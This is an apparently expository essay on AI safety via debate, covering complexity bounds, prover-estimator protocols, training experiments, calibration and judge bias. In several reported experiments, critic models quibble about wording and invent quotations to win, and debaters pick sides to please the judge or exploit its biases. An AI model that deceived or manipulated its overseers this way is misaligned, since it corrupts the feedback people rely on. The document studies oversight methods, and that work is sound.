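The bound also requires the judge to be a black box. The proof changes a few rulings and leaves the rest alone, so it works only if the checker has no other knowledge that would exclude such a change. For example, Alice's argument that RSA-2048 is prime is as sensitive as possible, but the checker can refute its conclusion with the Miller-Rabin test, without asking about any interval. The bound doesn't apply there because the leaves are facts of arithmetic, which couldn't have been otherwise.

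The bound also applies to a fixed tree. If Alice knows a sturdier argument for the same claim, she can use it, and the checker will need fewer questions.

The bound treats Bob and the judge as one checker, so a leaf that Bob examines alone counts as much as one that a person rules on. But in practice Bob can predict rulings himself, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, so only the judge's questions take up people's time.

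The same division of labour could greatly reduce the human judging in Li and colleagues' protocol. Bob could make all 371 random draws himself, compare Alice's answer at each leaf with the ruling he predicts, and send the judge a single leaf where he expects her to lose. An honest Alice would be safe because all her leaves are correct. If Bob predicts well, people make one ruling instead of 371, and the lower bound limits only how much of his own work Bob can save, but if he predicts badly, he may miss the false leaf.

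### Why unlimited debaters need so few questions

*Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It introduces debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read from the question and the debate combined to always pick the right winner. For a million-bit question, it puts this number at around 20.

Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, the value Alice gave it and the values of its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so 23 bits are enough for about a million gates.

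The method extends to every problem in PSPACE. The debaters first hold a 2018-style debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would compute the verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in that computation. The judge no longer has to read the whole debate. For questions of *n* bits, the number of bits the judge reads grows only as log *n*, although the constant depends on the problem.

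A judge can't decide the question by reading much less. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places to look next, so reading ℓ bits gives access to fewer than 2^ℓ places. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs to read more than log₂ *n* bits. Choosing places at random could lower this by only about three bits. The figure of 20 for a million-bit question is this minimum. If the circuit has *n*² gates, the method above needs 43 bits, still very few.

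When a conclusion holds only if a million separate judgments are all correct, Li and colleagues' bound requires about a million questions, but here the judge reads about 23 bits. The judge can read so little because Bob has already found the fault and supplies the number of the faulty gate, which takes up about 20 of those bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the fault. With limited computing power, he could still find it in a circuit small enough to check gate by gate, as in doubly-efficient debate, but a hard problem in PSPACE could take him exponential time.

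The paper leaves open how many bits the judge needs when the debaters are limited or when the answers depend on human judgment. Li and colleagues' bound partly answers this. If Bob has to search for the flaw leaf by leaf, the search takes about ρ^*d* steps, even if the judge then rules only once.

### Why theorists want results that hold for any judge

A protocol might be able to beat the bound by using knowledge of how the judge works. This has worked very well when the judge is a computer program. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who can ask questions but doesn't trust the answers. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that the 2018 debate theorem covers with two debaters.

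The proof turns logic into algebra by replacing "*x* and *y*" with *x* × *y*, and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*. Like the multilinear extension, the resulting polynomial agrees with the logic at 0 and 1 but also has values at other numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree have different values almost everywhere, so the verifier can test a claim about an enormous number of cases at one random point.

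This fails if the computation includes questions to a person. The verifier might need the person's answer to a question whose first bit is 530, but no such question exists, because a question is a string of bits and each bit is 0 or 1. Debate avoids the problem because the debaters make ordinary statements that the judge can ask a person about.

A result relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers. The debate theorem relativises and Shamir's theorem doesn't. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has argued, in a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This matters for debate because the judges are people, and nobody can read a person's code.

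This rule of thumb has exceptions. If the judge is a proof checker such as Lean, its code is available, so methods that don't relativise may work. A result that relativises can also be of little use. The 2018 theorem, for example, requires debaters who can solve problems that no real model could.

There is also a firm limit on what one prover can do with an oracle. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove that there is no general way to give short, quickly checkable proofs for computations that query a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new query and the same answer whenever that query is repeated. This holds even if the prover and verifier can interact and the prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain informally that if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has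 to check them all.

### What structure in the judgments would buy

Chen and colleagues get around this impossibility by assuming more about the computation or the oracle. Their spot-checking method works if the result can survive a share ε of wrong answers, even when a wrong answer changes which questions come next. It has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
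2. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. She can later reveal any entry and prove that it belongs to the record, but she can no longer change it.
3. She proves, using standard cryptography, that the recorded answers lead to the result she claims. The verifier doesn't need the oracle for this step.
4. The verifier chooses 2/ε entries at random and checks them with the oracle.

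If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the verifier's 2/ε checks all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. When ε is 1%, the verifier makes 200 checks, however long the computation is. Making 459 checks would reduce the chance of missing the lie to 1%.

This method doesn't beat the lower bound. Li and colleagues show that the sensitivity of such a computation is at most of order 1/ε, and the verifier asks roughly that many questions. Chen and colleagues remove the need for a second debater but don't reduce the judge's time. They also have a version without cryptography that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

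Their other method works however fragile the computation is and requires the verifier to ask the oracle only one question, but the oracle's answers must come from a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes her questions as numbers and finds a polynomial *G* that gives the first question at 1, the second at 2, and so on. A second polynomial, *F*, gives the oracle's answer to whatever question *G* produces. She commits to both and proves that these questions and answers lead to her result. The verifier then picks a random number *u*, asks the oracle for its answer to *G*(*u*), and compares it with *F*(*u*).

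If the prover has changed even one answer, her *F* differs from the true polynomial almost everywhere. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, the two can agree at no more than 100 million points. If the verifier chooses at random from 2¹²⁸ numbers, the chance that the prover goes undetected is at most about 3 in 10³¹.

A conclusion that depends on a million correct answers therefore takes one question instead of about a million. The lower bound doesn't apply because its proof has to change a few answers without changing the others. That is impossible if the answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, for the same reason that changing one entry in a table of 20-bit strings changes its multilinear extension almost everywhere.

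Human judgment is very unlikely to have this structure. The judge would have to give the exact value of the polynomial at *G*(*u*), which will almost never be a meaningful question. In principle, a table of a person's answers to every possible question could be extended to define that value. But for 1,000-bit questions the table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and nobody could compute the value. One inconsistent answer would also change the polynomial's value at almost every point.

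The method is more plausible for a fixed database, which Chen and colleagues give as an example. Someone the verifier trusts would still have to read the whole database to find the value at *u*, but a computer could do that.

Chen and colleagues suggest studying "learnable" oracles next, which a simple machine-learning model could imitate. These seem to describe human judgment better, but Chen and colleagues have no theorem for them. Developers could also train a model to predict the judge's rulings and use classical interactive proofs on the model, since they have its code. These proofs would show only what the model predicts, so they would be no more reliable than its predictions. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the algebraic methods will carry over to people, but they don't rule out some other way of relaxing the black-box assumption.

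### Can Bob use what he knows?

Bob may know more than the lower bound assumes. In the proof, he learns about the facts only by asking about leaves. A real Bob may run on the same weights as Alice and often has a good idea whether an intermediate claim is true. If he could always tell which half of a million-step argument contained the flaw, he would find the flaw in 20 choices, and the judge would rule once. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power.

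In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes hoped for a protocol that would detect when the debaters could quickly locate any flaw in an argument. Such a protocol relies on this kind of knowledge. It could accept arguments that are long and unstable when written out for people, as long as the debaters can search them quickly. Barnes didn't expect it to bring out everything a model knows, because a model may know things for which it has no argument that people can understand.

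It is hard to find out what Bob would have noticed. Developers could plant errors in true arguments and measure how often he finds them, but a liar chooses her errors more carefully, so Bob might catch nearly all the planted ones and still miss hers. Barnes offered the idea as a hope and gave no protocol or proof.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, published in June 2024, does propose a protocol, in which Bob can test Alice on problems that he has made up. After she has written out her answers for the current step, he has two options:

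- He picks an answer that he believes is wrong, and the debate continues from there.
- He gives a fresh copy of Alice a related problem whose solution he secretly knows. If the copy fails, he may continue the debate on that problem, where he has the advantage. If it succeeds, he has to pick one of Alice's original answers after all.

Bob can make up suitable problems for RSA-2048, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how easily this can fail for other problems. It uses puzzles built on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. If the puzzle is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can choose the input first and compute the output from it. But if the output is fixed in advance, as in the proof-of-work puzzles behind Bitcoin, he can find the input only by solving the puzzle.

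One possible remedy is to let Bob reverse the test. He makes up a problem and a candidate solution, and if the candidate fails, he changes the problem so that failing the original test counts as success. Alice must then be able to solve the reversed problems too, and these can be far harder. For example, a computer can quickly find a route between two places that is at most a given length, if one exists. Finding a route that is longer than that length and never visits the same place twice is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

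Nobody has proved that the protocol works. If Alice says she doesn't know the answer to Bob's problem, this counts against her only if the original problem is about equally hard. The researchers didn't know how to state that assumption usefully.

In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested a simpler test for milder cases. If someone asks for the best solution to a problem, Alice may offer the best she has found, knowing that a longer search might find a better one. Bob can find it if he has more computing power. The judge could therefore run the debate twice, giving a different debater the extra power each time, and see whether the answer changes. This wouldn't work for RSA-2048, because a moderate amount of extra power wouldn't help either debater find the factors. To deal with such cases, researchers would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with further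 structure that Bob can exploit.

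## Do models learn the honest strategy in training?

The theorems about prover-estimator debate describe what happens once both debaters play well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a good enough Bob exists for every Alice, but developers can't build that Bob by following the proof. They would have to train two ordinary language models by having them debate and adjusting their weights after each batch to make higher-reward behavior more likely. The theorems don't guarantee that this training leads to an honest Alice.

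### Why two beginners may not improve

Each debater's incentive to learn the honest strategy depends on the other's skill. Alice gains from true answers only when Bob's first estimate is accurate enough, so if he answers 50% to every question, she has no reason to prefer the truth. Bob has no reason to be accurate if Alice says "too low" and "too high" at random, because her bets then average zero whatever estimate he gives.

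Pretrained models already know something about most questions, which gives training a starting point, but the training signal is still weak. With ρ = 3 and two levels, a true answer is worth at most 1/27 of a point more than a false one, while the judge's ruling alone can raise or lower the payoff by almost a full point. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes nearly 1,500 debates with true answers, and as many with false ones, before the difference in average payoff is twice its standard error.

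Skilled debaters can also keep adjusting to each other without settling on a strategy. Suppose Alice notices that Bob overrates the fourth subclaim. He lowers that estimate, she moves on to the seventh, and by the time he has corrected that one he may be overrating the fourth again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier papers with learning rules under which play, averaged over the whole of training, approaches an equilibrium. But developers normally keep the last version of a model, which can be far from the average. Both earlier papers also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

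Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their paper by recommending that experiments give the two debaters different roles. Alice would propose and defend a solution, and Bob would look for flaws and assess how plausible her evidence is. In much earlier work, the debaters differed only in who spoke first. Separate roles also suit open-ended tasks, which don't come with two ready-made answers to assign to the debaters.

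They also want debaters to state their uncertainty in numbers. For example, developers could have both models read Alice's argument one step at a time and say whether each claim seems true. The probabilities the models assign to "yes" would show where they disagree. This should work well for ordinary mistakes, though not for obfuscated arguments.

They say that Bob needs several updates for each update to Alice, but not how many. In the simplified version of their proof, he makes at most 51,200 corrections for nine subclaims and a δ of 0.1. A correction in the proof is not the same as an update to a neural network, but the figure suggests that a handful of updates may not be enough.

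### Guan and Hou's experiment

Guan and Hou describe their work as the first attempt to train language models at prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate's main claim was that a particular option was correct. The prover broke this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. At the end, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge and checked the last claim several times, and the majority result decided the outcome.

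Guan and Hou trained the prover and the estimator separately, starting both from the same Llama model. Most of their results come from a 1-billion-parameter model, and they repeated the experiment with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. In each round of training, they ran three full debates per question and then trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared gap between its probability and the stand-in judge's answer. They updated the prover only every fifth round, in line with the theorists' advice, using a reinforcement learning method that penalised it for moving away from the original model.

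Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated, although it avoided some of the worst values seen with a frozen model. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. The larger models showed no steady progress either, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

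In a debate transcript from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't capture the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They mean that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something this kind of training can learn, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

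The prover had very little chance to learn. It was updated every fifth round for about 100 rounds, so it received around 20 updates, each with a penalty for changing. All three models were also small by 2026 standards, so their shared failure is weak evidence about the effect of scale. The accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret because Guan and Hou don't report how many subclaims were true. If six in ten were, an estimator that always output "true" would have scored the same.

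The rewards also differed from those in the theory, where Bob learns from losing bets to Alice and the judge rules on one small claim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on the stand-in judge's answers to the subclaims. They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct final answers, and they don't describe stakes that grow from level to level. This was a reasonable way to start training two inexperienced debaters, but it means the experiment can't show whether the incentives in the theorem fail.

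The experiment also did not test obfuscation. To save computing power, Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow and the lists of subclaims short, and they planted no hidden flaws. The irrelevant subclaims raise a separate problem. The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that her subclaims settle the claim, but the training did not specifically reward her for producing subclaims that do.

Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits and say that their results don't refute the protocol. They suggest starting with final claims that a computer can check exactly, and training the estimator on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are good. Developers could also restrict the prover to certain kinds of subclaim, such as a quotation from the passage. The prover and estimator would train together only after these steps, and tests with hidden flaws would come last. This order makes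 sense because the estimator's probabilities would already be good when the prover started learning from them.

### What larger models have learned

Larger models have made progress in a simpler kind of debate. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles. As Alice it solved a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticised the solution. A weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The debate had no recursion, and no model stated a probability.

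Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability matters more because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The team also checked whether the debaters were cycling through strategies in response to each other, by having each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. Their results were then fairly steady, with no clear cycles. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, which supports the advice that Bob should keep adapting. But the team trained the two roles together on roughly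 equal shares of each batch, so the experiment doesn't test whether Bob needs extra updates.

Alice became more truthful in this experiment, but Bob didn't. He received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected her answer, even if it was right. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training. By the end he rarely conceded and had learned to quibble about the wording of problems. He invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened.

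Ignorance doesn't explain Bob's behaviour, because he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the team used the correct answers to train him as a classifier. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. This is mildly encouraging for prover-estimator debate, where Bob only has to estimate, not persuade.

Training could even overcome an instruction to be dishonest. The team told Alice to give wrong final answers, and at first she did, sometimes revealing that she had been told to. As training went on, she ignored the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and her peak accuracy was close to the ordinary Alice's. The team calls this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop as easily.

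A similar experiment had less favourable results. The DeepMind team reports that Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, trained debaters on mathematics and saw accuracy rise, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The team suspects that the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues' model had almost mastered its problems before training.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't change any model weights in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. They sample several solutions to each question and several criticisms of each solution, and a judge model estimates the proposer's chance of winning for every pair. The critic picks the criticism that lowers this chance most, and the proposer picks the solution with the highest chance against its most damaging criticism. This follows the order in the theory, where Alice commits and Bob gives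 his best reply. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini as debaters, choosing from ten samples was enough to raise accuracy substantially and, in some cases, to mislead the judge. According to the DeepMind team's summary, adding a critic helped, but optimising the critic added little. Gould and colleagues regard success in this test as necessary but not sufficient for training to work.

Debate-like training has also been used at large scale in mathematics. Li and colleagues mention a system trained to write proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

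### Can debating models state usable probabilities?

Prover-estimator debate needs Bob's probabilities to be well calibrated. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports a test of debaters' confidence, in which ten language models took part in 60 policy debates. After each round, each debater privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100%, and an average above 50% shows overconfidence.

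The models' average confidence that they would win started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or higher. The models were also overconfident against identical copies of themselves, and their average confidence in those debates rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their stated confidence rose to 57.1% during the debate. Asking the models to think about how they might lose reduced their overconfidence.

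Overconfidence of this kind would disrupt Barnes and Christiano's 2020 rules, under which debaters give up points to pursue a disagreement they expect to win. Two debaters who are each 83% sure of winning would both keep giving up points. Overconfidence matters less for prover-estimator debate, because Bob, the estimator, estimates whether claims are true and doesn't rate his own performance. Prasad and Nguyen also didn't reward the models for accurate confidence estimates, so their result shows how models behave without such training.

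*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) comes closer to Bob's task. In it, several similar AI agents discuss whether statements are supported by evidence. Their confidence after the second round correlated at only 0.10 with whether they were right, but at 0.69 with their first-round confidence. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the agents' confidence was higher for the right one about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, but those given with 90% or more were right only about 58%.

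If Bob assigned 95% probability to claims that were true 58% of the time, Alice could easily exploit him by always saying "too high", gaining 0.37 of the stake on average. In principle, Bob would also learn from this to stop being overconfident.

Researchers have begun to train models directly for calibration. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents learn through reinforcement learning to state accurate confidence and to use the confidence that others state, since a model may ignore another's stated confidence even when it is accurate. These agents cooperate, so the method doesn't show whether they would stay calibrated against an opponent who looks for mistakes. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) points out that most work on calibration covers single questions, while models easily change their position when a user disagrees.

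The strongest recent models can often judge an answer better than a weaker judge can, which is a cruder version of the skill Bob needs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one copy of a model solve a problem and a second copy agree or disagree with the answer. They measured how well a weaker model could tell right answers from wrong ones with and without the second copy's verdict. The score averages the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong answers.

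| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. Still, their comparison suggests it is sensible to check before training whether Bob recognises right answers better than the judge does, because if he doesn't, he has little to contribute. The critics only agreed or disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show whether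 they could have given accurate probabilities.

### Do debaters argue for what they believe?

A debater may also hold one view and argue for another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this with moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each of 300 questions five times, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent.

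Carro and colleagues asked models to choose a side before a debate. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour when given a description of a judge who would probably disagree with their own view, but they rarely switched when told nothing about the judge. This is what one would expect of debaters trying to win, so the position a debater defends may not be what it believes.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play this character. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its rulings, regardless of which models were arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, the debaters would have won more often when arguing for their own side even if belief had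 no effect on how well they argued. GPT-5 also compared arguments by the same model for both sides and found the ones against the model's own view clearer and more relevant, which fits this explanation.

The study took the model's belief to be the answer it gave most often, so the results provide more evidence about how debaters adapt to a judge than about whether they can state accurate probabilities.

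### Learning what the judge will accept

Carro and colleagues told the models what the judge was like, but in training, debaters may have to work this out from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues built a theory of this problem. Their debaters start with a set of possible judges and don't know which one is real. In each round:

1. Alice receives a question and predicts the answer, yes or no.
2. Alice argues for her prediction and Bob argues against it.
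3. The judge rules "yes" or "no" on the basis of these arguments.

The debaters see the ruling but never the correct answer, and the two can differ because a judge may rule wrongly if one side argues badly. Every possible judge is still sound in the sense of the 2018 theorem, meaning that Alice has an argument that wins against every reply exactly when her prediction is correct. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong predictions she makes over the whole sequence.

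Lechner and colleagues first show that counting wins and losses is a poor way to assess Bob. If Alice is right and argues perfectly, Bob loses whatever he does. In the worst case this happens in every round, so all his strategies are equally good by a worst-case standard, even one that helps Alice win with false answers. They give an example in which such a strategy lets Alice start with a false answer a quarter of the time and keep winning with it forever.

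They therefore count only the losses that Bob could have avoided, which they call his regret. Alice could in principle win every round, so her regret is her number of losses. The number of wrong predictions is at most the sum of the two regrets, because whenever Alice predicts wrongly, either she loses the round or Bob loses a round he could have won. In the same example, debaters who minimise their regret make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

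### An example where adversarial debaters never learn

Low regret is not always enough. Lechner and colleagues describe a set of questions in which every answer but one must be "no". The remaining question may have either answer, and the judge always rules correctly on it, whatever the debaters argue. For each of the others, Alice has two possible arguments, but only one survives Bob's reply, and she cannot predict which.

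Alice loses about half of the rounds if every question is an ordinary one she hasn't seen before, even though all her predictions are right. No strategy can guarantee her a better result in the worst case. Suppose she also guesses at random each time she gets the special question. She loses about half of those rounds too, so her worst case is no worse, and by this standard she is playing optimally. But if the special question keeps coming up, she keeps getting it wrong half the time, although the first ruling told her the answer. Debaters who work together to make correct predictions remember that ruling and make at most one mistake.

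This example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Lechner and colleagues draw, which is that adversarial debaters can't learn. Under the same standard, an adversarial Alice who keeps guessing and one who remembers the first ruling are both optimal, although the one who remembers makes at most one mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably favor the Alice who remembers, because guessing loses rounds that remembering would win.

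It is also unclear how developers could get the debaters to cooperate in this way. Developers can't reward correct predictions directly, because they don't have the correct answers. If they rewarded both debaters for rulings that matched Alice's prediction, Bob would have no reason to expose a false answer. The cooperative results therefore show how fast debaters could learn if they already aimed for correct answers.

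### Why a few wrong verdicts can do so much damage

Let *d* (not the depth of an argument tree) be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperative debaters can guarantee when the judge never errs. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some sets of possible judges, any debaters must make on the order of *dk* mistakes when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. They also give a strategy based on majority votes that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average for any set of judges.

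A version of their example with *d* = 10 shows how the errors multiply. The debaters get the same question in every round and have 40 possible arguments. If the answer is "yes", exactly one of these arguments convinces the judge that the answer is "yes", whichever debater uses it. If the answer is "no", none of them does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. Until they find the convincing argument, they don't know the answer, and by alternating between "yes" and "no" they make 10 mistakes.

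Suppose the judge may wrongly say "no" the first five times someone uses the convincing argument. To rule out "yes", the debaters have to try every argument six times. This takes 120 rounds, and they make 60 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

Random errors can be just as harmful if they are common enough. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, every question has the same unknown answer, and three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead the judge to it. Debaters who choose their arguments at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the sequence is. But if a random third of the verdicts are replaced by the wrong answer, the judge is right only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, so the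 verdicts carry no information about the answer and no strategy does better than guessing.

These are worst cases. In the example with 40 arguments, every wrong verdict falls where it does the most harm, and real mistakes may be spread more evenly. Language models have also read a great deal about what people find convincing, so they may begin with a much narrower set of possible judges and a smaller *d*. On the other hand, the theory assumes a limited number of wrong verdicts. If a judge always makes the same mistake, the debaters will learn it as part of the judge's standard.

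## What if the judge errs or one debater knows more?

In the formal models, the judge is an oracle, and a claim at the bottom of the tree counts as true if the oracle accepts it. If the judge errs, a debate can therefore work exactly as proved and still train Alice to give wrong answers. Prover-estimator debate also relies on Bob having access to whatever Alice knows.

Repeated sampling helps when people's answers vary at random, but it doesn't help with a shared bias. If most people make the same mistake, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

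### Splitting the problem in two

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving described debate as a faster way to evaluate a computation that is too large to run. The full computation would expand every branch of the argument and have people rule on every leaf. He then split safety into two questions:

1. Would the full computation be safe, even with small changes to its details?
2. Does training by debate produce the same result as the full computation, or as one of these slightly changed versions?

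The debate theorems address only question 2. Suppose developers ask whether a drug is safe, and people would wrongly dismiss every claim about its side effects. The full computation would result in the answer "safe", and a perfect debate would reach the same wrong answer with much less work.

### A judge with a consistent bias

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the same post, asked what happens if people always find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks the one that goes to the judge, so she controls the tone. Bob could try to predict the judge's rulings and state those as his probabilities. Steiner thought this would fail because the rulings don't have to be consistent. Alice can then catch Bob either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

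For example, suppose 90% of patients survive an operation, and the question is whether the risk is acceptable. The judge says yes if Alice writes that 90% survive, and no if she writes that 10% die. As in the earlier example with nine studies, the stakes are 1/9 for the opening reward, then 1/3 and 1.

If Bob says 50%, Alice can call this too low and use the wording about survival, or call it too high and use the wording about deaths. Bob knows how the judge will rule on either wording. He loses least by switching to that ruling at once, but he still loses 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.167. With her expected opening reward of 0.056, Alice gets about 0.222, twice what an honest Alice gets from a truthful Bob when the judge is reliable. No other first estimate gives Bob a smaller loss, and Alice gets the same reward whether her answer to the main question is right or wrong.

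The soundness theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct answer to the claim, and here the result depends on the wording. If the judge instead called the risk unacceptable under every wording, Bob could predict the judge's answer and the theorem would apply, but training would then reward Alice for agreeing with the judge's mistake.

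Irving replied that a systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe even before debate is used. He thought protocols might tolerate some kinds of systematic error, but called the problem a big issue. He was particularly concerned about automated safety research, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

The sensitivity limit in Li and colleagues' protocol offers some protection. In the earlier tree with nine studies per claim and four levels, Alice relies on 1,296 leaves, and her claim can be false only if at least 16 of them are false. The judge would have to accept all 16 before the full computation gave the wrong answer. But Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could write all 16 to exploit the same bias in the judge.

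### How easily can debaters sway a judge?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or another tactic aimed at a known bias. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty.

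On average, the tactics shifted people's choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that presentation can sway judges, but the size of the effect may not carry over to debate training. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's text unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy. On the other hand, debaters trained on thousands of verdicts might find much more effective tactics. Recursive protocols give the judge a single small claim, which leaves less room for long-winded arguments but doesn't remove the effect of wording.

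Models that stand in for human judges have biases too. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers in 14 of 20 combinations of models and debate formats. These errors are dangerous in training because they reward false claims. Tests with model judges may also be a poor guide to how people would rule. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people correct their initial beliefs but did not help weaker models do so.

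### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to handle errors when nobody knows where they are. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, measured over some distribution of questions. Bob then gets an extra power:

1. He chooses a rule that marks certain questions. It may mark at most a share ε of the distribution.
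2. If the debate asks the judge a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on up to ten. Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the judge can rule on each paper. If 66 papers support it, Bob would have to overrule 17 rulings to remove the majority, so Alice wins. If only 55 do, he needs to overrule six, so she loses even though her claim is true.

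Alice can't win with a false claim by relying on the judge's errors. If the judge is wrong on at most ten questions and Bob knows which, he can mark and correct them all. Irving states, without writing out a proof, that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any share ε of the questions. He is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob can then mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently.

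The guarantee depends heavily on which questions developers use to measure errors. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions from the other 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that mistakes in AI agents' research will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Developers can instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. They can observe these questions, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

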